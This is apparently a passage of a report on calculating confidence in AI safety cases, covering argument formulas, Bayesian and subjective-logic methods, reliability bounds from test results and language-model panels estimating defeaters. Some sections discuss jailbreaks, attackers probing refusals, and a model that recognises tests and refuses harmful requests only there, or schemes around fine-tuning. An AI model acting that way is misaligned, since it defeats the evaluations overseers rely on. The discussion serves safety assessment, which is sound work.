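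Suppose that a developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

so confidence in the parent is 99.5%. The step also has a sideclaim that the methods really are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in any sideclaim, so if this one is at 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

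That last figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the developer seems to lose confidence by adding the static analysis. The reason is that multiplying by the sideclaim treats any failure of independence as if it destroyed all the support. If the methods turn out to share a weakness, the developer should still have about 95% confidence from testing. Averaging the two possibilities gives

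0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99.1%.

The multiplication makes more sense for a sideclaim that the whole step depends on, such as the completeness of a list of hazards.

Other arguments divide the problem into separate parts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. They take the weighted average:

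0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

Multiplying by 99% confidence that the list of hazards is complete gives 89.6%.

One subclaim can also rule out everything that another rules out, and more. The weaker subclaim then adds nothing, so confidence in the parent claim equals the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such nested arguments, except to give a cautious estimate when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent. For example, if confidence in the two subclaims is 95% and 90%, the cautious estimate is 95%, whereas assuming independence would give 99.5%.

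Finally, subclaims can be cumulative, so that each depends on the success of the one before. The seven-day claim is cumulative because nobody can respond to an attack that the monitoring missed. The right calculation is therefore the chance of detection, times the chance of revision given detection, times the chance of removal given both. The three figures are already conditional in this way, so the old product is correct for them. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8%, but they leave out the 80% sideclaim about delays. Including it under their own rule for sideclaims gives 17% again, and each part still needs about 99.3%. The revision helps developers whose evidence overlaps, but not when every stage of an emergency plan has to work.

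The choice of formula can matter more than the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the answers range from 55% to 99.7%:

| How the subclaims support the parent | Result | What the result is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | at least 55% | All three are true |
| All needed, independent | 61.2% | All three are true |
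| All needed, each building on the last | 76.1% | All three are true |
| Separate parts of the problem, equal weights | 85% | The one part that applies is under control |
| Separate parts, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% | The one part that applies is under control |
| Nested support for one claim | 90% | The strongest line of support holds |
| Independent support for one claim | 99.7% | At least one line of support holds |

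The calculation for subclaims that build on each other uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% for the last two. The final column is an interpretation of each formula, which matters because a decision-maker needs the probability that the top claim is true.

### Can averaging hide a hazard?

The weighted average is a correct probability when exactly one of the parts will apply. For example, an aircraft about to make a single flight has a 60% chance of meeting clear weather, a 30% chance of rain and a 10% chance of ice. If the engineers are 90% confident that it can cope with clear weather, 95% with rain and 80% with ice, the chance that it copes with the weather it meets is 90.5%.

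Over many flights the aircraft will meet all three kinds of weather. The chance that it can cope with all of them is at most 80%, the lowest of the three figures, and only 68.4% if coping with each kind is independent of coping with the others. A safety case usually covers a period of use in which several hazards may arise, so the average is the wrong figure for a claim that all of them are under control.

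In the cyber case, this mistake could reverse the release decision. Suppose that conventional attacks account for 95% of the risk and novel attacks for 5%, and that the reviewer has 99% confidence in the subclaim about conventional attacks but only 80% in the one about novel attacks. The weighted average is about 98%, which would pass a 95% threshold. But if a failure of either subclaim would make the top claim false, the reviewer cannot have more than 80% confidence in the top claim. With the invented stakes used earlier for limited release, a gain of 0.3 if the claim is true and a loss of 10 if it is false, using the average gives an expected value of about +0.1. At 80% confidence the expected value is −1.76, and the company should withhold the model.

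The average can be useful if its weights are shares of the total risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow. If each weight is a hazard's share of the expected harm, and each confidence figure is the chance that the developer has eliminated that hazard, then 90.5% is the share of the harm that the developer can expect to have removed. A decision-maker could use that to estimate the loss from a release. It is not the probability that the remaining risk is acceptable, because 9.5% of a very large expected harm may be too much.

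### The same belief counted twice

The rule for diverse evidence raises a similar question. It treats the 95% for testing as the share of concerns that testing rules out. But Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in evidence as the probability of the claim given the evidence, which depends partly on what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence. Multiplying the doubts can therefore count that earlier belief twice.

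Suppose that 90% of comparable programs have no unreachable code, and the assessor starts from that figure. If confidence is still 90% after the static analysis, the analysis has taught the assessor nothing, and the right figure after both methods is the 95% from testing. The product of doubts gives 99.5%. The correct calculation, for two pieces of evidence that are independent once one knows whether the claim is true, uses odds:

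combined odds = (odds after testing × odds after analysis) / odds beforehand.

Here the odds are 19 to 1 after testing, 9 to 1 after analysis and 9 to 1 before either, so the combined odds are 19 to 1, or 95%. An assessor who started at 50% confidence would reach 99.4%, close to the 99.5% that Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives. One who started at 80% would reach 97.7%, leaving 2.3% doubt, more than four times the formula's 0.5%.

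The logical check offers some protection, since an assessor who measured the weight of the static analysis in the first example would find it to be zero. The check would not correct the figure when evidence adds something, but less than it seems to. A reviewer who relies on two lines of evidence should therefore record the starting belief as well as the confidence after each line.

### Bayesian networks

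When subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow represents an influence. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. Software then calculates how a change in one part of the network affects the rest.

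Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a program that passes or fails a set of tests. The oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, comes from the same specification as the program. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong together, and the tests may miss the fault. With the invented input probabilities in their example, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing. A program that fails still has a 59% chance of being correct, because the oracle may be wrong. If the assessors first establish that the specification is easy to test against, the chance that a faulty program passes falls to 13%.

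Bloomfield and Rushby also estimate confidence in the program by averaging their confidence in three subclaims: that it passed its tests (97%), that the specification is correct (99%) and that the oracle is correct (92%). The average, 96%, is too high because the argument needs all three subclaims to be true, and the probability of that cannot exceed 92%, the lowest of the three. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that averaging ignores the connections between the subclaims, so they turn to a network.

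A network requires assessors to state what depends on what and gives every number a definite meaning, but it also needs many more numbers. An assessor has to estimate how likely the oracle is to be correct, how likely it is to be correct if the specification is wrong, and how often a faulty program passes with a bad oracle. Software cannot derive the network from the safety case, because the argument diagram does not show these dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use networks only for the steps that need them. They admit that they made up the inputs in their example, and they see the main benefit as learning which relationships matter.

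### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A reviewer who is 50% confident that a system is safe may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. For example, a reviewer might assign 60% to "safe", 10% to "unsafe" and 30% to "could be either". Belief in safety is 60%, and the plausibility of safety, which is one minus the belief in "unsafe", is 90%. The gap between the two measures how much the reviewer does not know.

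The theory has a rule for combining independent sources, but critics have questioned it and researchers have proposed many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby see the number of competing rules as a sign that the matter isn't settled. They also think that methods of this kind use a single calculation for too many tasks, namely judging whether an argument is sound, weighing objections to it and measuring its strength.

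Subjective logic, a related system, describes an opinion by its belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability one would assign without any evidence. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against, the usual formulas are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2),

and the overall probability is b + a × u. Suppose that the base rate is 50%. Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.80, an uncertainty of 0.20 and a probability of 90%. With 98 favourable results and 10 unfavourable ones, the probability is also 90%, but the uncertainty is below 0.02. A reviewer who reports only "90%" hides this difference. The uncertainty shows how easily new results could move the figure, which is what MacGillivray wanted assessors to report.

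*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to calculate confidence through a whole argument. The assessor classifies each group of subclaims as parts that are all needed, alternatives, or several sources of evidence for one claim, and each type has its own formula. For every link in the argument, the assessor also gives two opinions about the conclusion, one for the case where the supporting claim is true and one for the case where it is false. An assessor who doubts an inference has to say so in these opinions and cannot assume that it works.

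In their worked example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its support is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the argument passes through three links and 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. With weaker, more realistic evidence, the top claim gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Long arguments therefore lose confidence much as they did under the old product formula. By the same arithmetic, a chain of ten such links would leave a belief of 0.60.

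The example also assumes that if the support for a claim is false, the claim is certainly false. Herd and colleagues chose this assumption to be cautious, but it makes no distinction between a dangerous model and a harmless one with a bad safety case. A decision-maker who wanted the probability of harm would instead have to estimate how likely the model is to be safe when the argument fails.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their formulas need independent evidence and that evidence in practice is often not independent, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. An assessor also has to supply more opinions as the argument grows. Their example shows how the calculation works but does not test whether it gives accurate results.

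### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In a 2016 report for NASA and a later journal article, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in arguments of this kind. Most used Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory or related theories. As Barrett and colleagues recount, Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them by experiment or against historical cases. When Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, they got implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

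One of their counterexamples, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, concerns a method by Zhao and colleagues that converts an argument into Bayesian networks of a standard form. The top claim is that a system is safe. Two subclaims support it, that the developer has identified and eliminated hazard A and has done the same for hazard B. The argument also relies on the list of hazards being complete. In the original example, confidence in the list is 85% and the method gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

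| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Zhao and colleagues' method | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

With only 0.01% confidence that the hazard list is complete, the assessor is almost certain that the developer has overlooked a hazard, yet confidence in safety has fallen by only about three percentage points. A company using this method could skip most of its search for hazards with little effect on the result.

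The right-hand column shows Bloomfield and Rushby's reply. They treat the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by 90%, the figure that Zhao and colleagues' example gives for the two subclaims combined. They add that an assessor would never calculate the bottom row, because nobody could judge a sideclaim with 0.01% confidence to be true, so the case would already have failed the logical check. The reply succeeds against this example. The multiplied figure may be too low, since a system can be safe even if its developer missed something, but it falls by a sensible amount as confidence in the list's completeness falls.

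Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to another group of counterexamples is less convincing. Graydon and Holloway describe an argument with about 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods still give a high figure for the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their own formulas would too, but say that the weak subclaim would fail the logical check first. That answer works for a subclaim at 5%, but not for one that an assessor accepts at 80%, the figure for one subclaim in their own example of separate hazards. If the other 19 are at 99% and all have equal weight, the average is 98.05%, although the chance that all 20 are true is at most 80%.

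Graydon and Holloway also show that a developer can raise an average by splitting its strongest subclaim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and a smaller test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to tie the weights to the risk, so that the ten new subclaims share the original's half of the weight and the average stays at 72.5%.

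The replies do not provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids certain absurd results, but they do not compare its figures with how often real claims turned out to be true. Their defence also depends heavily on the acceptance step, for which they set no minimum confidence, so one assessor may accept a subclaim that another would reject. A reviewer who reports an average should therefore also report the lowest subclaim figure, which needs no calculation and is an upper limit on the probability that every subclaim is true.

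## How test results and doubt about the argument limit claims of low risk

Most confidence figures in a safety case come from expert judgement, but some can be calculated from test results. If a system completes enough tests without failing, engineers can use statistics to set an upper limit on how often it fails. They have long used this method for software that acts only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

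### What a run of passes supports

Suppose that a developer wants to show that a model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers send it n such requests, and it refuses them all. If the model has a probability p of complying with any one request, and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need enough trials that a model at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

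0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Stricter claims take proportionally more, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Some flight-critical aircraft systems have a target of one failure per billion hours, and supporting that by testing alone would take more than 300,000 years of failure-free running.

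*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) lists the assumptions behind such a calculation. The testers must notice every failure, and each test case must be as likely to be selected as it is to arise in real use. The trials must also be independent, so that once p is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. In the example, the grader has to recognise every harmful answer, and the test requests have to resemble the ones real users will send.

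Even when all of this holds, "95% confidence" can have two meanings, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) distinguishes. In classical statistics, it means that a system worse than the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. In Bayesian statistics, it means that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, given the results and the assessor's prior beliefs. Safety cases use "confidence" in the Bayesian sense, and the two figures can differ widely. For example, if 900 of 1,000 models are just bad enough to break the limit and the other 100 never fail, about 45 of the bad models will pass the 2,995 trials, along with all 100 good ones. Nearly a third of the models that pass are therefore bad, so an assessor who knows the original mix should have only 69% confidence in a model that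 has passed.

A decision-maker also needs to know how often the model will fail in use and how much harm each failure will do. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests will fail about 1,000 times in a million requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that in many cases a supposedly safe model rarely produces harmful outputs but would still produce some at the scale of deployment. The 95% figure also does not measure how bad the model is if the claim is false.

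### From a doubtful claim to a chance of failure

The main protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant's whole safety case then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and extensive testing after the licence was granted supported the revised figure.

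Bishop and colleagues recall that people at one stage seemed to reason that if they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. This built a safety margin into acceptance, but nobody had settled how confident the regulator needed to be or what should happen to the remaining doubt.

To find out when the reasoning works, they consider an expert who has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, and who will say nothing more. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most y. If it is false, the system might fail every time. The chance of failure can therefore be as high as

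(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If the expert claims a failure probability y of at most 0.0001 per demand, with 1% doubt about that claim, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.0101. Almost all of this comes from the doubt, so the bound would still be about 0.01 if the expert strengthened the claim to one failure in a billion demands with the same doubt. To support a bound of 0.001 with y at 0.0001, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the claim, and few experts could reliably tell that apart from 99%.

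The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, and even a short test can rule that out. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert has 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure. More testing brings it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert has said nothing about how likely smaller values are. It can fall further if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might defend that belief about a very simple program. It would be hard to defend about a large AI model's refusals.

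The bound also shows how much information a reviewer leaves out by reporting only a verdict or a single confidence figure. After the 2,995 refusals, an assessor who began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next request at 1 in 2,997, or 0.03%. Someone who knew only that "we are 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000" would have to allow for a chance of failure as high as 5.1%, about 150 times as much.

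A figure that is cautious for one decision can mislead in another. Suppose a team has 1% doubt that the failure probability per demand is below 0.0001. The worst-case chance of failure is then 0.0101 on a single demand, and about 10% for at least one failure in 1,000 demands. If the team instead took 0.0101 as the true failure rate, it would conclude that a failure in 1,000 demands was almost certain. Bishop and colleagues therefore warn against reusing the single-demand bound this way, and recommend working out the worst case separately for each question.

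### Starting from the few beliefs an assessor can defend

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which is a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors rarely have grounds for so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few probabilities that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Its result is the worst one given by any prior consistent with those probabilities. The x + y − xy bound is a simple case, with one belief and no test results.

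*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for the chance that software will handle its next m demands without failing. The solution allows for any finite number of such beliefs and for tests in which the software sometimes failed.

In one example, the assessor wants about a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. A full uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that. The worst case now requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. Failures during testing raise both totals:

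| Failures during testing | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The gap comes entirely from how the probability is spread within each range. The uniform prior spreads the top range's probability evenly up to a failure rate of 100%, and testing soon rules out most of those values. The worst-case prior puts all of that probability on a single rate, about 1 in 4,200 by Salako and Muhammad's formula when there are no failures. A system with that rate could plausibly pass thousands of tests and still fail in the next 46 demands. An assessor who has no reason to prefer one spread to the other cannot justify claiming that 4,602 tests are enough.

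Under this method, if the assessor moved the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, a single failure would make the target unreachable, however many successes followed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs can support. Their result is useful to a reviewer mainly as a sensitivity analysis. If the full prior and the worst case lead to different decisions, somebody has to justify the details of the prior.

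They also point out that the method is a special case of a decision rule in which the assessor compares the worst expected result of accepting with the worst expected result of rejecting, across all priors that fit the stated beliefs. This resembles Wald's worst-case rule, except that the worst case is over priors instead of outcomes.

### When more passes stop helping

These calculations still assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when assessors are not quite sure of that. In their model, one result can influence the next, so successes and failures may cluster. The assessors wanted to know whether a system failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and they gave this kind of clustering a 5% probability.

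At first, the worst-case confidence rose with each passed test, almost as fast as if the tests were known to be independent. It then levelled off and began to fall, and with enough passes it would approach zero. In the extreme case, a system that breaks the limit can have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

The fall occurs because a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail a fair test. If no failure ever appears, the results start to fit better with a bad system and tests that cannot expose it, either because the tests are too easy or because the grader misses failures. A fall to zero is only the worst case, however. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that the problem largely disappears when the assessor gives some probability to the system being free of faults, since a perfect system would also pass every test.

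A perfect record is therefore a reason to check the tests. The developer of the model that refused 2,995 requests might learn more by having someone else check the grader on answers known to be harmful than by sending another 3,000 similar requests.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some safety cases rest on calculations of risks far too small to test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

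P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The reader's overall chance of a catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Bishop and colleagues' bound has the same structure, but it assumes the worst if the claim is false, whereas Ord and colleagues call for an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed.

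"Probing the Improbable" supports the 1 in 1,000 figure for flaws with data on published research. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Neither study measures how often safety arguments have serious flaws, since many errors are harmless and many serious ones never lead to a retraction.

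The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States is a more direct example. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a significant flaw in the analysis. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held up despite the flaw.

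Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a flaw should raise a very low risk estimate, even though a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. They also argue that using independent arguments reduces the chance of error, in reply to the objection that no amount of work could show that anything is safe if every argument might be flawed. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed.

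Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate. A mistake in a proof that the Earth will survive does not make the Earth's destruction likely, but their reasoning makes it hard to accept extremely small figures as stated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that any upper limit on the collider's total risk must mostly reflect the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

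The problem is probably worse for AI, because attackers who would misuse a capable model already exist, whereas dangerous strange matter may not. A safety case might put the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people at one in 100 million, well within the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave as an example. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the total yearly chance is about one in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. Making the original calculation more precise would not change that.

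### Where AI evaluations break the assumptions

Tests of AI models seldom meet the conditions that make 2,995 trials meaningful. One reason is that nobody has a reliable description of real use from which to draw test cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the environment in which people will use a general-purpose model is typically unknown. Developers rely on random testing and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods "deliver very low confidence". *Estimating Tail Risks* also used fixed sets of prompts, and leaves modelling what ordinary users ask to future work.

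The number of trials can also be misleading. An AI model may answer the same request differently each time, so testers can add trials by repeating a prompt or by writing a new one. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every model tested sometimes failed when the researchers repeated fixed prompts. For the model used to calibrate the tests, the estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number. But testers also need varied prompts, because sending 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 results, none of which will reveal a weakness that the 30 prompts don't touch.

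A model and its uses also change after testing, as users find new tasks for it and developers update it or connect it to new tools. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that even their more general statistical model cannot represent software whose failure rate changes with updates. A developer that applies an old test result to a new version needs a separate argument that the change did not matter.

Attackers deliberately break the sampling assumption. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. If a model complies with one harmful request in 2,000, an attacker who sends 10,000 independently worded requests has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would need fewer requests, because each refusal helps them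 decide what to try next. A failure rate averaged over typical requests is therefore a poor measure of the risk from someone searching for requests that make the model fail.

For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the answer also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two early Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones. Testers started each model ten times from a prepared position before each milestone, and each model failed all 40 of its attempts. The researchers asked how many attempts an agent could make in deployment while they could still be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the whole task was no more than 1%.

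If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the 40 failures support a budget of at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 failures support a budget of 10 attempts. A safety case that reported "40 failures out of 40" without saying which rule applies would leave the supported budget uncertain by a factor of about 17.

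Both budgets assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent never has a better chance at a milestone in deployment than it had in the tests. An agent that learns from its mistakes would violate this assumption, as would a hidden factor that affects every step. For example, an agent that tries each of two steps once completes both 1% of the time if each has an independent 10% chance of success, but 10% of the time if a single hidden factor with a 10% probability makes both succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check whether results from prepared positions carry over to deployment.

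A model that could recognise tests would cause a similar problem, because the same hidden factor would affect every trial. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model can tell tests from real use and refuses harmful requests only in tests. Such a model would pass all 2,995 trials, or even three million, so more passes would never lower the 2%. They would raise it slightly, by ruling out other kinds of unsafe model that would have failed. Even if the trials settled every other doubt about the 1 in 1,000 claim, the x + y − xy bound would stay at about 2.1%.

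To reduce that doubt, the reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves when it might suspect a test, such as records of its answers to real users during a limited release. The developer can also make the safety case depend less on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard", a separate and simpler component that checks the main system's behaviour as it runs. Engineers can assure the guard to a much higher standard. For cyberattacks, though, a guard would have to recognise harmful help in all its forms, and an attacker could search for the ones it misses, too.

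## Trials of how people and language models judge safety cases

Test results can supply some of the confidence figures in a safety case, but assessors still have to judge whether the tests resemble real use and whether the argument is sound. Thresholds and decision calculations depend on these judgements, and both become unreliable if assessors disagree widely or share a bias.

### Human reviewers

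Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, wrote that nobody had adequate answers to basic questions, such as what it means to have some degree of confidence in a claim. They quoted critics who wanted an objective assessment that different people could repeat. They proposed measuring confidence by how many of the identified defeaters, or reasons for doubt, the developer has eliminated. Two reviewers could easily agree that a developer had eliminated eight out of ten, but the count does not show how serious the other two are or how many nobody thought of.

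*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also concern other properties, such as security. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the practitioners had a negative view of methods that put a number on confidence, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the inputs. But no more than two practitioners named any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way they gained confidence. The interviews therefore show that practitioners distrust these methods, but give little evidence about how well the methods work.

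Interviews also cannot show whether reviewers would reach the same verdict on the same case, or how many of its errors they would find. Researchers would have to test this by giving several reviewers the same case with flaws planted in it, which neither Goodenough and colleagues nor the interview study did. The experts on the Sizewell B software disagreed about its failure probability, but one licensing dispute cannot show how often experts disagree or who tends to be right.

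Evidence on the effect of asking people to defend a case is also indirect. Barrett and colleagues argue that developers need outside challengers because of motivated reasoning, in which people who want a particular conclusion look for information that supports it. They rely on general psychology research, which does not establish how strong the effect is among safety reviewers. A direct test would give two groups the same flawed case, ask one to defend it and the other to attack it, and compare how many flaws each group found and how confident each became.

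### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they tried the Delphi method with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In this method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst, and each copy estimated the probability of the event in question. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, the copies saw a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave most weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

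To validate the procedure, Barrett and colleagues ran it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. The humans had more recent information, since the comparison used their last forecasts before each question closed.

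A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If 40 out of 100 events happen, someone who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who gives 90% to the 40 events that happen and 10% to the other 60 is far more useful but less well calibrated, because all of the events given 90% happened and none of those given 10% did. The panel's cautious answers may have helped its score in this way.

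The panel also tended to disagree more when its forecast was wrong, though the result narrowly missed the usual 5% level of statistical significance (p = 0.053). If larger trials confirmed it, a wide spread of answers would be a useful warning to a decision-maker. The 95% intervals that Barrett and colleagues put around the forecasts are less informative, because they are calculated as if each forecast rested on ten observations. A forecast of 70% then gets an interval of roughly 40% to 90%. Assuming a hundred observations would narrow it to roughly 60% to 80% without any new evidence about the panel's errors.

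Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that eight defeaters in the cyber template were justified, and ran the whole procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
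| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| Combined scores may miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have limited sight of how others enhance a model | 62% | 7 points |
| Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Models may scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

They expect developers to resolve most of these doubts before finishing a real case, so the high figures apply to a template. They also see the small variation between runs as a strength of the method, since an outsider could repeat the procedure and get similar numbers.

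Repeatable answers can still be wrong. Every run used the same model, so an error in what it had learned would appear in all ten. The estimates cannot be checked yet because nobody knows which of the eight doubts are justified, and success in forecasting news events may not carry over to judging safety arguments. Seven of the eight estimates are between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the panel barely distinguished between those doubts.

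Rough estimates can still help when mistakes do little harm. Barrett and colleagues suggest using them to decide which defeater to investigate first. In the simplest version, the developer adds the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence the case would gain if the developer refuted it, then divides the sum by the effort of investigating. With invented inputs, slow detection of attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38, and executives' reluctance to shut a model down scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. If the other inputs stay the same, slow detection remains first unless its probability falls below 43%, so the 75% estimate could be 30 points too high without changing the order. The wrong order would mostly waste time, because the developer has to deal with both doubts anyway.

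### Language models as reviewers

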